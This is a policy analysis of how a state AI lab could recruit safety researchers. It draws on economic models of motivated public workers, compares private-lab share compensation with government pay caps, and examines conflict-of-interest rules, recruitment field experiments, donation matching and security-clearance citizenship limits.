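
Researchers can also help without moving to the state lab. *Altruism and Occupational Choice* (Morduch and Szafarz, 2019) discusses workers who take a better-paid job and donate some of the money. A researcher who expects the state lab to find someone just as good could stay at the private lab and donate the $350,000 difference in pay, which before tax might fund roughly one more safety worker at a non-profit.

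### People who want an easier job

Delfgaauw and Dur (2004), in *Incentives and Workers' Motivation in the Public Sector*, look more closely at who might fill the posts that dedicated workers want. Their model has regular workers, dedicated workers who enjoy putting effort into a public job, and "lazy" workers, who find effort harder than others do. The label is unkind, since they note that someone caring for children or a sick relative may also find long hours harder.

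When the public employer can verify only whether workers meet a minimum level of effort, it pays everyone the same wage and dismisses those who fall below the minimum. Lazy workers do the minimum and value the job for its light load. Dedicated workers may do much more, but they could also earn more in the private sector. The lowest wage that attracts dedicated workers can therefore be more than enough to attract lazy ones.

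Suppose lazy workers accept a wage of 1 and do 0.5 units of work, while dedicated workers require 1.2 and do 1 unit. Dedicated workers cost less per unit of work, 1.2 against 2, but the employer cannot tell the two types apart, so a wage of 1.2 attracts both. If half of the applicants are dedicated, the work costs 1.6 per unit on average, and the employer does better to pay the higher wage. If only one in ten is dedicated, it costs about 2.2, and the employer does better to offer 1 and hire only lazy workers. In this example, the employer hires no dedicated workers when they make up less than a fifth of the applicants.

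Delfgaauw and Dur acknowledge that there is little evidence for the stereotype of the lazy civil servant, and their model does not imply that public employees are lazier on average. They look instead at people who changed sector. In a long-running study of people who left Wisconsin high schools in 1957, 50% of those who moved from a private first job to a public last job agreed that they were lazy at times, compared with 40% of those who went the other way. In a 2002 Dutch survey, 15.8% of people who had moved into central government gave workload as a main reason for leaving their old job, compared with 1.5% of those who had moved out.

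For universities and research institutes, the closest comparison to a lab, the gap was much smaller (12.7% against 9.3%), with only 31 leavers in the sample. In education, the gap was reversed. The Dutch figures may partly reflect real differences in workload between particular jobs.

The theory would matter for a state lab if its managers could not tell good safety research from work that meets only the minimum standard. Other researchers can often judge whether a colleague's experiments are serious, so a lab that used them as reviewers could verify more effort than a welfare office can. Crowding out also happens only when there are more acceptable applicants than posts, so it is a greater danger in junior or administrative jobs than in senior research posts that the lab has trouble filling. A good researcher who wants a 40-hour week may still be well worth hiring.

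### Applicants from both extremes

Applicants may also disagree about what the job is for. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, studies officials who make decisions about other people, such as police officers and welfare staff. The employer cannot see which outcomes an applicant favours. Prendergast finds that selection can become "bifurcated", with the agency attracting both the people it most wants and those it least wants.

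An office that decides who receives welfare benefits may attract both people who want to enforce strict rules and people who want to let more claimants through. Both groups will accept low pay for the chance to influence the decisions. People with mild views get little satisfaction from that influence, so they take better-paid jobs elsewhere.

A state lab could attract a similar mixture. Some researchers may believe their country has to build powerful AI before its rivals do, and others may want to stop its development and think they can do most about it from inside. Suppose their views are scored from −1, for people who want to stop, to +1, for those who want the greatest speed. If a post gives its holder satisfaction equal to half their score's distance from zero, and taking it means a pay cut that offsets 0.3 of that satisfaction, only people with scores below −0.6 or above +0.6 will apply.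 The applicants' average score might be exactly zero, although none of them holds a moderate view.

An earlier version, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), sets out three conditions under which this should happen: applicants have strong preferences, the job leaves room for judgement, and the pay is low enough to keep some people away. A driving-licence office meets neither of the first two conditions, but a frontier lab would probably meet both. If the sacrifice in the example falls to 0.1, everyone beyond −0.2 or +0.2 applies, and if it falls to zero, the gap in the middle disappears. But if closer supervision cuts the satisfaction to a fifth of the distance from zero, nobody will accept the sacrifice of 0.3. A government therefore cannot attract moderate safety researchers through closer supervision alone and must also pay them more.

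Some bias may be useful in a safety tester. Prendergast points out that some mistakes are more likely to be reported than others. A customer who receives too little change complains, while one who receives too much may keep quiet. Similarly, a development team will appeal if testers wrongly hold back its model, but has no reason to complain if they wrongly approve it. On Prendergast's argument, it may help to hire testers who are somewhat hostile to the people they check, because they will work harder to find the faults that nobody else will report. A researcher who is uneasy about AI development might therefore test models better than an enthusiast.

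The model assumes that officials report whatever they find and that their bias affects only how hard they look. But a researcher determined to stop the lab might exaggerate a danger, and one determined to win a race might hide it, so a real lab would need a second team to repeat the important tests. The assumption that employers cannot see applicants' preferences is also too strong. Many AI researchers have argued in public about how fast development should go, and a government could read what they wrote. It might then reject applicants at both extremes, or only at the one it disliked.

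### Which employer gets the ablest researchers

A state lab could attract committed people and still lose the best researchers. Barigozzi and Burani (2019), in *Competition for Talent when Firms' Mission Matters*, study a mission-led employer and a for-profit firm competing for workers who differ in ability and motivation. At every ability level, the most motivated workers choose the mission-led employer. The most able workers favour whichever employer gains more from an extra unit of their work, because it can afford to pay more for ability.

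In the simplest case the employers can see ability but not motivation, which is roughly true of senior researchers with long publication records. Motivation, m, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and workers enjoy it only at the mission-led employer. A worker chooses that employer if m is above

m* = ⅓ × [1 + (k₁² − k₂²) / 2a]

Here k₁ is what a unit of work is worth to the for-profit firm, k₂ is what it is worth to the mission-led employer, and a is how burdensome the worker finds effort, which is lower for abler people. If k₁ and k₂ are equal, m* is ⅓ whatever the worker's ability. In the table, a is 1 for able workers and 2 for less able ones.

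| Who gains more from a unit of work | k₁² − k₂² | Able workers choosing the mission-led employer | Less able workers choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit firm, by a lot | 3 | 17% | 42% |
| For-profit firm, by a little | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| Neither | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| Mission-led employer, by a little | −1 | 83% | 75% |

A testing institute with little computing power is probably in the top row. It would get few of the most able researchers, and those who came would be exceptionally committed, since they would need an m above 0.83. A state lab with as much computing power as the largest companies might do much better, because a good researcher could achieve more there. But employers in the model can set pay freely, and a state lab with a salary cap could not.

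Delfgaauw and Dur (2010) argue in *Managerial Talent, Motivation, and Self-Selection into Public Management* that if enough people like public service, the public sector can fill its management posts cheaply, so it rewards ability less and the ablest managers tend to go private. They cite French evidence that the pay penalty at the top of the public sector looks much smaller when researchers follow the same individuals over time, which suggests that people with the highest earning power had already chosen private jobs. They argue that raising public pay to private levels is not cost-efficient, because most public work gets done more cheaply without the ablest managers. That conclusion may not apply to a frontier lab, where the harm from one overlooked danger could outweigh many years of saved salaries.

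The result also depends on what people enjoy about the mission. Someone who likes working for the public gets the same satisfaction however much he or she achieves, so abler people are drawn more to the better-paid job. But if the satisfaction comes from one's own contribution, abler people get more of it because they contribute more. Delfgaauw and Dur find that the public sector is then no longer at a disadvantage in attracting able people. In *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers*, Barigozzi and Burani (2015) also find that workers sort by motivation and not by ability when they value their own contribution and neither employer is strong enough to hire everyone. The mission-led employer's staff would then be abler than average only if motivated people were already abler. Nobody has measured whether the most committed safety researchers are also the most skilled.

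Good management may matter as much as the mission. In the Dutch survey, 66% of the people who left universities and research institutes for private jobs named some aspect of management as a main reason, compared with 31% of those who moved the other way. A state lab that recruited well could still lose its researchers if their managers didn't understand their work.

If the most motivated researchers moved to a state lab, the private labs would lose them. In *Workers' Motivation and Quality of Services in Mission-Driven Sectors*, Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer (2025) find that a mixture of mission-led and ordinary firms can be better for society than either kind alone, because mission-led firms make better use of motivated workers and ordinary firms keep their costs down. Their main example is nursing homes. A poor nursing home mostly harms its own residents, whereas a dangerous model from the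 least careful lab could harm people everywhere. Gathering the most motivated workers in one place may therefore be a worse idea in AI than in elderly care, unless the state lab's work also makes the private labs' models safer.

### Conditions for attraction and repulsion

The theories disagree about a state lab mostly because they start from different conditions.

| Mechanism | The state lab attracts able, committed safety researchers if | It repels them, or attracts other people, if |
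|---|---|---|
| Owners who fill gaps or pocket extra effort | Private labs do this and the state does not | Private labs leave safety gaps open, or the state also fills gaps or cuts budgets |
| Replaceability | The likely alternative hire is careless, and the private lab can easily replace the researcher | Good candidates are already waiting, or leaving would damage the private lab's safety work |
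| Easy jobs | Managers can recognise good work, or few applicants want a light load | Pay is flat, checks are weak and many applicants want a light load |
| Opposed extremes | Pay is close to private levels, or the lab can learn applicants' views | Pay is low, views are strong and staff have wide discretion |
| Ability and motivation | The lab gains as much from able people as private labs do, and can pay accordingly | Private labs gain more from them, or a cap limits public pay |

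A government could change several of these conditions, but some changes have opposite effects in different theories. In Prendergast's model, higher pay brings moderate people back into the applicant pool, but in the models of Francois and of Delfgaauw and Dur, it also attracts people who will do as little as possible. That risk is smaller if experienced safety researchers choose the staff and review their work, so a state lab would probably benefit more from raising pay after hiring a few such researchers.

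## Pay in private labs and in government

How much a government would have to raise pay depends on what safety researchers already earn. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings and job postings now allow a rough estimate of pay at one frontier lab. Most of the gap with government pay comes from shares rather than salaries.

### What the private labs pay

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a posting for its San Francisco office, offers a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 plus shares. What looks like an older version of the posting offered $315,000 to $340,000, so the midpoint has risen by about 30%. For a similar research post paid in pounds, Anthropic offers £250,000 to £270,000, also with shares.

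The shares are usually worth more than the salary. Anthropic's compensation costs in the third quarter averaged $106,920 a month per employee, or about $1.28 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Stock-based compensation in the same quarter came to $1.07 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*), or roughly $808,000 a year for each of about 5,300 employees.

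These averages cover everyone from office staff to research leads, and Anthropic doesn't publish a separate figure for safety researchers. A year's shares may also be worth more than the averages suggest. At the end of September, the company had yet to record as an expense another $32.3 billion of restricted stock, which employees receive only if they stay long enough. That is about $6.1 million per employee, though some of it may be for work they have already done.

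Shares from earlier years have made many Anthropic employees rich. At the opening sale price of $83, employees held about $232 billion, or an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*). At least 400 early hires had $100 million or more. These are gross figures, since the total is $83 multiplied by the 2.8 billion shares behind employees' stock options and restricted stock (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*). Employees must pay the exercise price of their options, and they normally lose whatever has not vested if they leave. Someone who joined this summer probably has a small fraction of the average.

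The other labs publish less about pay. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, a senior safety post, at $555,000 plus shares. The same month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Alphabet's accounts do not separate Google DeepMind's staff from the rest of the company, so there is no comparable average for DeepMind.

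These companies can afford such pay because each employee brings in so much money. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million, about five times what it spends on the average employee, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies have so much more talent than governments partly because investors' money lets them pay much higher salaries (openparliament.ca). He did not think a government could easily correct the imbalance.

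### What governments can pay

The main US federal pay scale, the General Schedule, stops just below $200,000. An agency can ask permission to pay about $250,000, a cabinet secretary's salary, for a post it considers critical. Agencies can also offer recruitment and retention bonuses, but total pay for the year, including these bonuses, is normally limited to about the same amount.

Congress has made exceptions to the standard federal pay scales. The National Institutes of Health can hire some scientists under a separate public-health law. Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious-disease institute, earned $434,312 under that law in 2020, more than the president. Financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission have their own pay scales. Congress could make a similar exception for a government lab.

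Contractor-operated laboratories are allowed to pay more than federal agencies. Federal law limits how much of any one employee's pay the government will reimburse, but the limit was about $670,000 in 2025, and agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Few people at the national laboratories earn close to that. The laboratories generally set salaries by comparison with other research employers, and the government reviews the results and has to agree to high pay. Their scientists' pay is therefore usually much closer to federal rates than to Anthropic's.

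Britain has made an exception to ordinary civil service pay for researchers at its AI Security Institute. The institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed in September 2026, offers £65,000 to £145,000 across five levels. Each salary combines an ordinary base with a technical allowance. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so researchers would earn about half as much without the allowance.

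In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465, without such an allowance, for a post that required eligibility for the highest common level of security vetting. The AI Security Institute's lowest salary is well above that, but the bottom of its scale has not kept up with the private labs. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of an advert from October 2025 or earlier, gives the same £65,000 to £75,000 for the lowest level. The base has since risen from £35,720 to £39,850, and the allowance has fallen by the same amount.

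### One researcher's discount

The table compares four possible government offers with the pay of a hypothetical mid-career alignment researcher at Anthropic in San Francisco. The researcher earns a salary of $425,000, the middle of the company's advertised range, and receives the company average of $808,000 a year in shares. The last two government offers show what existing law would allow and are not typical salaries.

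| Government offer | Yearly pay | Discount, salary only | Discount, salary and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal scale | $197,000 | $228,000 | $1,036,000 |
| Top of the federal scales | $250,000 | $175,000 | $983,000 |
| A special scale, at Fauci's 2020 salary | $434,000 | None | $799,000 |
| Contractor, at the reimbursement limit | $670,000 | None | $563,000 |

At the top of the federal scales, the researcher gives up 41% of the private salary, but 80% of total pay when shares are included. With shares, the discount is nearly three times the $350,000 in the hypothetical example at the start. Either of the last two offers would exceed the private salary, but the researcher would still be more than $500,000 a year worse off because of the lost shares.

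A dollar in shares is worth less than a dollar in cash, especially to someone whose savings are mostly in the same company. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later (Canelakes 2026, *Voluntary, revocable*). If the researcher values shares at only half their market price, the discount at a salary of $250,000 falls from $983,000 to $579,000. But a safety researcher probably receives more shares than the average employee.

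In Britain, a researcher in the middle of the AI Security Institute's third level earns £110,000, compared with £260,000 at Anthropic before any shares. That is 58% less, a larger gap than the 41% at the top of the American scales. The British institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, worth almost £18,000 a year at the third level, though Anthropic may contribute to pensions too. Despite the larger salary gap, the British institute has over 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has money for about 43, so the gap alone doesn't decide how many people a government can hire.

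The discount also matters less to someone who is already rich. An early employee with $20 million in the bank can live well on $250,000 a year, but a colleague who joined last spring, with a mortgage and mostly unvested shares, may not be able to consider the same offer. As Anthropic's early staff become free to sell their shares in 2027, the number of experienced people who can afford to take a government salary could rise sharply.

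### When a researcher has to sell

American conflict-of-interest law complicates leaving a lab for government. A criminal statute bars executive-branch employees from working on any matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. Holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares are exempt for matters that involve a particular company, but almost anyone who has worked at a frontier lab for a year or two will own more than that.

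A new employee with such shares must stay out of every matter that affects the company, get a waiver, or sell. Staying out may suit an official who meets the company once a year, but a researcher at a state lab would have little left to do if they could not test Anthropic's models or advise on rules for them. A waiver is hard to justify when the shares are worth millions.

The rule has a good purpose. A tester with $5 million in Anthropic shares would have a reason to pass Anthropic's models and to find fault with OpenAI's. Even if that tester were scrupulous, a rival company or a court would give the verdict little weight.

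A researcher who has to sell shares appears to lose nothing, because they get the market price. Congress also lets them apply for a certificate that postpones capital gains tax, provided that they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. For someone with all their savings in one company, selling may even be a good financial decision.

Still, the move can cost far more than the cut in salary. Suppose the researcher has $5 million in vested shares and another $2 million that will vest over the next few years. Resigning means losing the $2 million, which equals more than 11 years of the $175,000 salary cut. The researcher would also lose those shares by moving to OpenAI, but a rival lab can replace them with its own, and a government has no shares to offer.

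A researcher who sells the other $5 million in shares gives up any later rise in their price. If the shares rose by 10%, the researcher would miss out on $500,000, or nearly three years of the salary discount. The shares could just as easily fall, but safety researchers often expect larger and faster advances in AI than most investors do, and those who do will probably see a forced sale as a heavy loss.

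Employees who move to government may also be unable to sell their shares in time. According to Fore, Anthropic's ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Canelakes adds that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. A researcher who joined the government this winter could therefore be unable to do the job while holding the shares, but also unable to sell them. At a company that is not publicly traded, the conflict could last for years, since employees can usually sell only when the company arranges it.

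LawAI points out that restrictions also continue after government service ends. They let a researcher return to a private lab but limit what they can say to the government on the lab's behalf.

The criminal statute covers government employees but not contractors' staff, so a contractor-operated laboratory could let a researcher keep some shares, subject to the conflict rules in its contract. The government would still be wise to require researchers who test other companies' models to sell their shares. Shares matter less for researchers who study how to train models safely, so the contractor could be more lenient with them.

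### Three experiments on who applies

Theories conflict on how low pay affects the quality of applicants. Researchers have tested this in three field experiments by varying what a public job appeared to offer and recording who applied.

Mexico's federal government wanted to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month for the same job. Applicants took an exam that measured their intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

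The higher wage attracted more able applicants, who earned more in their other jobs and scored higher on the intelligence test. They also showed at least as much interest in public service as applicants at the low-wage sites. The higher wage raised the share of people who accepted the government's job offer by about 15 percentage points. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi estimate that raising the wage by 10% would bring in about 20% more recruits. The extra money helped most in the least attractive municipalities.

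Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) studied a different kind of reward in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* When Zambia created the post of community health assistant, recruitment posters in half of 48 districts stressed the chance to serve the community, and posters in the other half stressed the chance of a career in the health service. The job was the same everywhere, and all recruits later trained together and learned about the same career path, so any difference in their work had to come from who had applied and who got the job.

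The less talented applicants who responded to the career posters were less concerned with helping others, as critics of such rewards would expect. The selection panels mostly passed over them and hired talented applicants, who cared about the community as much as the recruits from the other districts did. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by 25%.

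*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found the opposite in Uganda. Deserranno worked with BRAC, a large development organisation that was recruiting village health promoters. The promoters give free health advice and earn money by selling medicines and other goods, so their incomes vary. In more than 300 villages, the recruiters truthfully mentioned a low, middling or high figure from the range that promoters earned elsewhere. The actual terms were the same in every village.

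The higher pay figures brought in more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill the post. But people who heard them thought the job did less good for the community, and those who cared most about helping others were less likely to apply. This mattered because the most socially motivated promoters stayed longer and performed better.

### Why the answers differ

The Ugandan villagers did not know what a health promoter was, so they took a high income as a sign that the job, which mixed charity with selling, was mostly selling. The Mexican applicants were considering a salaried government job in a poor area, which few people would mistake for a business. So higher pay seems to put off committed people mainly when they are unsure of the job's purpose and judge it by the pay.

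Who was hired also depended on how many candidates there were to choose from. In Zambia, the panels had enough good applicants to reject the unsuitable ones the career posters had attracted. A Ugandan village had far fewer candidates, so the mix of applicants had more influence on who got the job.

The experiments also measured motivation in different ways. In Mexico, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi measured it partly from applicants' answers in a hiring exam, where applicants had reason to sound devoted to public service, perhaps more so when the job paid better. Ashraf and Deserranno both followed recruits on the job, which makes their evidence on commitment stronger than that from Mexico, where recruits were not followed.

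None of these studies involved people with outside options like those of AI researchers. The higher Mexican wage was a third above the lower one, whereas the San Francisco researcher's package is almost five times the top salary on the ordinary federal scale. None of the experiments shows who would accept a pay cut that large.

The Mexican finding on ability probably holds in the same direction for AI researchers. Abler people had better-paid work to give up, so attracting them took a higher wage. This effect should be stronger in AI, where the best researchers have much larger outside offers. I would not apply the 20% figure to researchers.

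The finding comes from a much smaller difference in pay, among people with much less to lose.

Deserranno's finding could also apply to a new state lab, because the lab would be unfamiliar and applicants might know little about its real purpose. But researchers would compare its pay with the private labs'. Someone who gives up a $1.2 million package for a $500,000 government salary is still making a large sacrifice, and colleagues would be unlikely to conclude that the job was for people who wanted to get rich.

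### Does low pay select the committed?

A higher public salary can attract a more committed group of researchers, because their outside options differ so much. Defenders of low public salaries often argue instead that only people who believe in the work will accept them.

Suppose 100 researchers are considering a state lab. Forty are in high demand and earn $1.2 million a year elsewhere, including shares. The other 60 earn $300,000. Half of each group are committed to the lab's mission and would give up to $500,000 a year for it. The rest would give up no more than $50,000 a year for an interesting job.

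| State lab's yearly pay | Who applies | Committed share of applicants | Applicants in high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | All 60 lower earners | 50% | 0 |
| $750,000 | All 60 lower earners and the 20 committed high earners | 63% | 20, all committed |
| $1,150,000 | Everyone | 50% | 40, half committed |

At $250,000, the applicants are no more committed than the field overall, and the lab gets none of the people in high demand. Tripling the pay makes the applicants both more able and more likely to be committed. If the lab can recognise the 20 high earners by their published work, it can hire only people who are both able and committed. Pay stops working as a test of commitment only when it comes close to the private level.

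These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds as long as the pay cut is a real sacrifice for the researchers the lab wants and small enough for some of them to accept. A single low salary is a poor way to achieve this, because one researcher would give up nearly $1 million a year and another $50,000. A lab would learn more about each person's commitment by offering somewhat less than their best private offer, though such offers would be hard to fit into a civil-service pay scale and might annoy colleagues paid less for the same work.

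Private labs pay well, but they also try to find people who care about more than money. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people motivated by the work. High pay doesn't guarantee that people stay. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September after one year, despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

### Giving money instead of labour

Committed researchers can also stay in a private lab and donate. Anthropic makes this unusually attractive by matching employees' gifts of shares, and about half of its staff take part, according to Canelakes. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matches at $95 a share.

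The San Francisco researcher could stay and give away $400,000 of shares each year, about half of the yearly award. If the match covers the whole gift, charities would receive $800,000 at the newer employees' rate and $1.6 million at the older rate. With the match, the gift could pay for two to four safety researchers at a non-profit, based on IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee. The donor would give up less than half of the $983,000 that moving to the government would cost.

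Making a large pledge shows commitment at least as clearly as accepting a low salary does, so the people who pass this test may have the best reason to stay where they are.

The comparison assumes that money can buy more safety research, but the same sum may soon buy less than it does now. Anthropic's planned giving, counting its own fund, employees' pledges and the matches, was worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Only some of this will go to AI safety, but even a small share would be enormous for a field whose non-profits mostly have a few dozen members or fewer. If many donors compete to fund the same experienced people, further donations will mostly raise salaries, and the field will gain more from another researcher than from another donation.

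A donor cannot simply pay for staff at a government lab, because federal law generally forbids anyone outside the government from adding to a civil servant's salary for government work. It is also easier to break a promise to give money later than to undo work already done. In its filing, Anthropic describes its founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

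If researchers think that their employer is making AI more dangerous, perhaps no donation can make up for the harm they see in staying. They also keep a financial interest in the company's success for as long as their donations depend on its share price. A state lab is therefore more likely to attract these researchers than those who simply want to do the most good with their earnings.

### What it would cost to pay more

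LawAI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists in the federal government at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive. That is true of a small testing agency, since the American institute's $15 million budget would pay for 12 researchers at $1.23 million each.

A frontier lab has a very different budget. Matching the whole private package for 200 safety researchers would cost about $247 million a year. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing will reach $3.1 billion a month, so a year of the researchers' compensation would equal about two and a half days of payments under that one contract. A government that could afford to build a frontier lab could afford to match private pay for its safety staff. The harder problem would be political, since ministers or members of Congress would have to defend salaries several times their own.

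The state could offer researchers cash instead of shares, paid after they have stayed for a few years. This would make up for some of the unvested stock they leave behind, without giving them a financial stake in an early release. The money could come through a contractor or a special pay scale, like the smaller British allowance.

Existing arrangements for borrowing staff are less useful. One federal scheme lets an agency split a person's salary with a university or non-profit, but LawAI notes that it excludes for-profit companies, where most of the best-paid researchers work. Another legal authority lets agencies bring in people from companies but provides no way to share the cost. Both were designed for temporary service, so a researcher whose shares will not fully vest for several years would have to decide whether to leave the private lab for good.

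## Security clearances and citizenship

A state lab that kept its best models secret would probably require security clearances, so a researcher who accepts its lower pay may still be unable to start work there. Some researchers are ineligible for a clearance (exclusion), while others could get one but won't apply or won't wait (deterrence). Faster processing and better pay can reduce deterrence but not exclusion.

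### How a clearance works

An American security clearance lets its holder see classified information up to a certain level. Secret covers information whose release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret covers information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave" damage. Some intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information, requires further approval. At any level, the holder must also need the information for their work.

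Researchers can apply for a security clearance only if an agency or an approved contractor sponsors them, usually after making a conditional job offer. They then fill in Standard Form 86, which asks about past homes and jobs, foreign relatives, travel, debts, drug use and mental health. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the higher levels, interview friends, colleagues and neighbours. An adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, some agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological examination. Contractors' employees go through the same process.

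Adjudicators are supposed to weigh a person's whole life, so few facts automatically disqualify an applicant. Foreign relatives matter because another government could put pressure on a researcher through them, and researchers can't do much about where their parents live. Drug use is also a common problem. LawAI reports that use within a year of applying often disqualifies a person, even if it was cannabis in a state that permits it. A researcher can stop using cannabis and apply a year later, but while some agencies overlook drug use after several years, others tolerate almost none.

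### How long it takes

The newest official figures show that clearance investigations have become faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, which covers April to June 2026, reports an average of 60 days for the tier that includes Top Secret, down from 157, and 40 days for the tier that includes Secret, down from 68.

Those averages cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reports the government's start-to-finish averages for contractors' staff, which include the slow cases. A first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days and a first Secret clearance takes 197. Of the 243 days, 126 pass after the investigation ends, while the case awaits a decision. For intelligence posts, the whole process takes nine to twelve months on average, and already having a clearance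 may not shorten it.

Even these figures may be wrong. Jones found in *DCSA Processing Times* that two official reports gave different times for Secret clearances in the same quarter, 104 and 92 days. Another trade article, *What DCSA Actually Does*, cites a December 2025 review by Congress's auditors that found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate. A reasonable guess is that a researcher who needs Top Secret access will wait about eight months.

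The council estimates that about 80% of the people it vets can start work after a preliminary check, though that figure includes many whose jobs involve no secrets. For classified work, an agency can grant an interim clearance, which experts told LawAI can save several months. Some agencies restrict interim clearances so heavily that they are of little use. A safety researcher could therefore start on time but spend months without access to the model they were hired to test.

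### How many researchers are citizens

An executive order limits clearances to US citizens, so even permanent residents cannot hold one. An agency can give a non-citizen with rare skills a limited access authorisation, but only for specific work and only up to the Secret level. A president could change the rule. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in 1942.

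Nobody has published the share of frontier lab researchers who are US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* confirms that company-level figures are not public. The available statistics mostly measure where people studied or were born.

The most quoted figure is that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. It counts people who published at a leading AI conference and earned their first degree at a Chinese university. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) uses the figure to suggest that a secret American AI project might be unable to complete background checks on much of the staff it wanted. But many of the researchers counted work in China and would never have been candidates for an American lab.

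*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that in a 2019 sample of researchers at American institutions, drawn from the same conference, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. Of the 100 with Chinese first degrees, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Some have probably become US citizens since then, but these statistics still count them as Chinese. A student from Beijing who went to Stanford at 18 counts as American but may still be a Chinese citizen.

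An American with a second nationality, such as French, can hold a clearance, although adjudicators may ask about it. Export law, unlike the clearance rules, generally treats green-card holders like citizens. It restricts other foreigners according to their nationality. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore work on export-controlled technology at a private lab but cannot get a clearance to do the same work for the government.

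Statistics on birthplace overstate how many tech workers are non-citizens. Lawfare reports that about 70% of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, but many are now citizens. It also reports that non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, though this measures citizenship only at graduation. Some graduates will remain non-citizens for most of their careers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an older estimate that an Indian with an AI doctorate would wait about 50 years for a green card.

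The labs are also hiring more people from abroad. Business Today (2026) counted 59 certified applications for H-1B work visas at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, up from 10 a year earlier, and 63 at OpenAI, up from 20. These are new applications, so they don't show what share of existing staff hold these visas.

If half of the 69% without an American first degree have become citizens, roughly 35% of researchers are not citizens. Counting foreigners who took their first degree in America might raise that to 40%. The evidence would fit anything from 25% to 60%, and safety researchers may differ from the conference authors.

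### From 100 researchers to 11

Suppose a state lab tries to recruit from 100 safety researchers at American frontier labs, and every post requires a Top Secret clearance. All the rates in this table are assumptions. The share of citizens comes from the estimate above, and the others are invented because no published figures exist for safety researchers.

| Step | Assumed rate | Researchers left |
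|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers at the private labs | | 100 |
| Are US citizens | 60% | 60 |
| Would take the job if it needed no clearance | 30% | 18 |
| Would also accept the vetting and the wait | Two-thirds | 12 |
| Pass | 90% | 11 |

Without the clearance requirement, 30 of the 100 would have joined the lab. Because of the requirement, the lab loses 19 of them: 12 who are not citizens, six who are put off by the vetting and one who fails it. If the vetting were quick and easy enough to put nobody off, the lab would still get only 16.

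The result depends heavily on the share of researchers who are non-citizens. If it were only 25%, the lab would get about 14 people, and if it were 60%, the lab would get seven. The table also assumes that citizens and non-citizens are equally willing to work for the American government. If citizens were more willing, excluding non-citizens would reduce the lab's staff by less. For example, if 40% of citizens and 15% of non-citizens were willing, there would still be 30 willing researchers before vetting, but only six would be non-citizens, and the lab would end up with 14 people.

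Clearance requirements could deter more or fewer applicants than the table assumes. Applicants can usually keep their present jobs while they wait, so they may lose little pay. But they have to turn down other offers without knowing whether they will pass, and in eight months the project that attracted them may have finished or changed. Some will dislike the polygraph or the idea of an investigator questioning their neighbours, and others will object only to the lifelong limits on what they may publish.

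Chinese-born citizens may feel particularly unwelcome. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Many prosecutions of Chinese researchers have collapsed. A naturalised American from Shanghai is eligible for a clearance but may never apply because they expect a long investigation and years of suspicion. If a state lab had few Chinese-born staff, its managers might wrongly blame the whole shortage on the citizenship rule.

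### Safety researchers and everyone else

A clearance requirement could also change the balance between safety researchers and capability researchers, who make models more powerful. Suppose the government recruits from 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capability researchers, so safety researchers make up 9% of the pool. If 60% of both groups are citizens, requiring citizenship leaves that share unchanged. If 60% of the safety researchers but only 50% of the capability researchers are citizens, the share rises to 11%.

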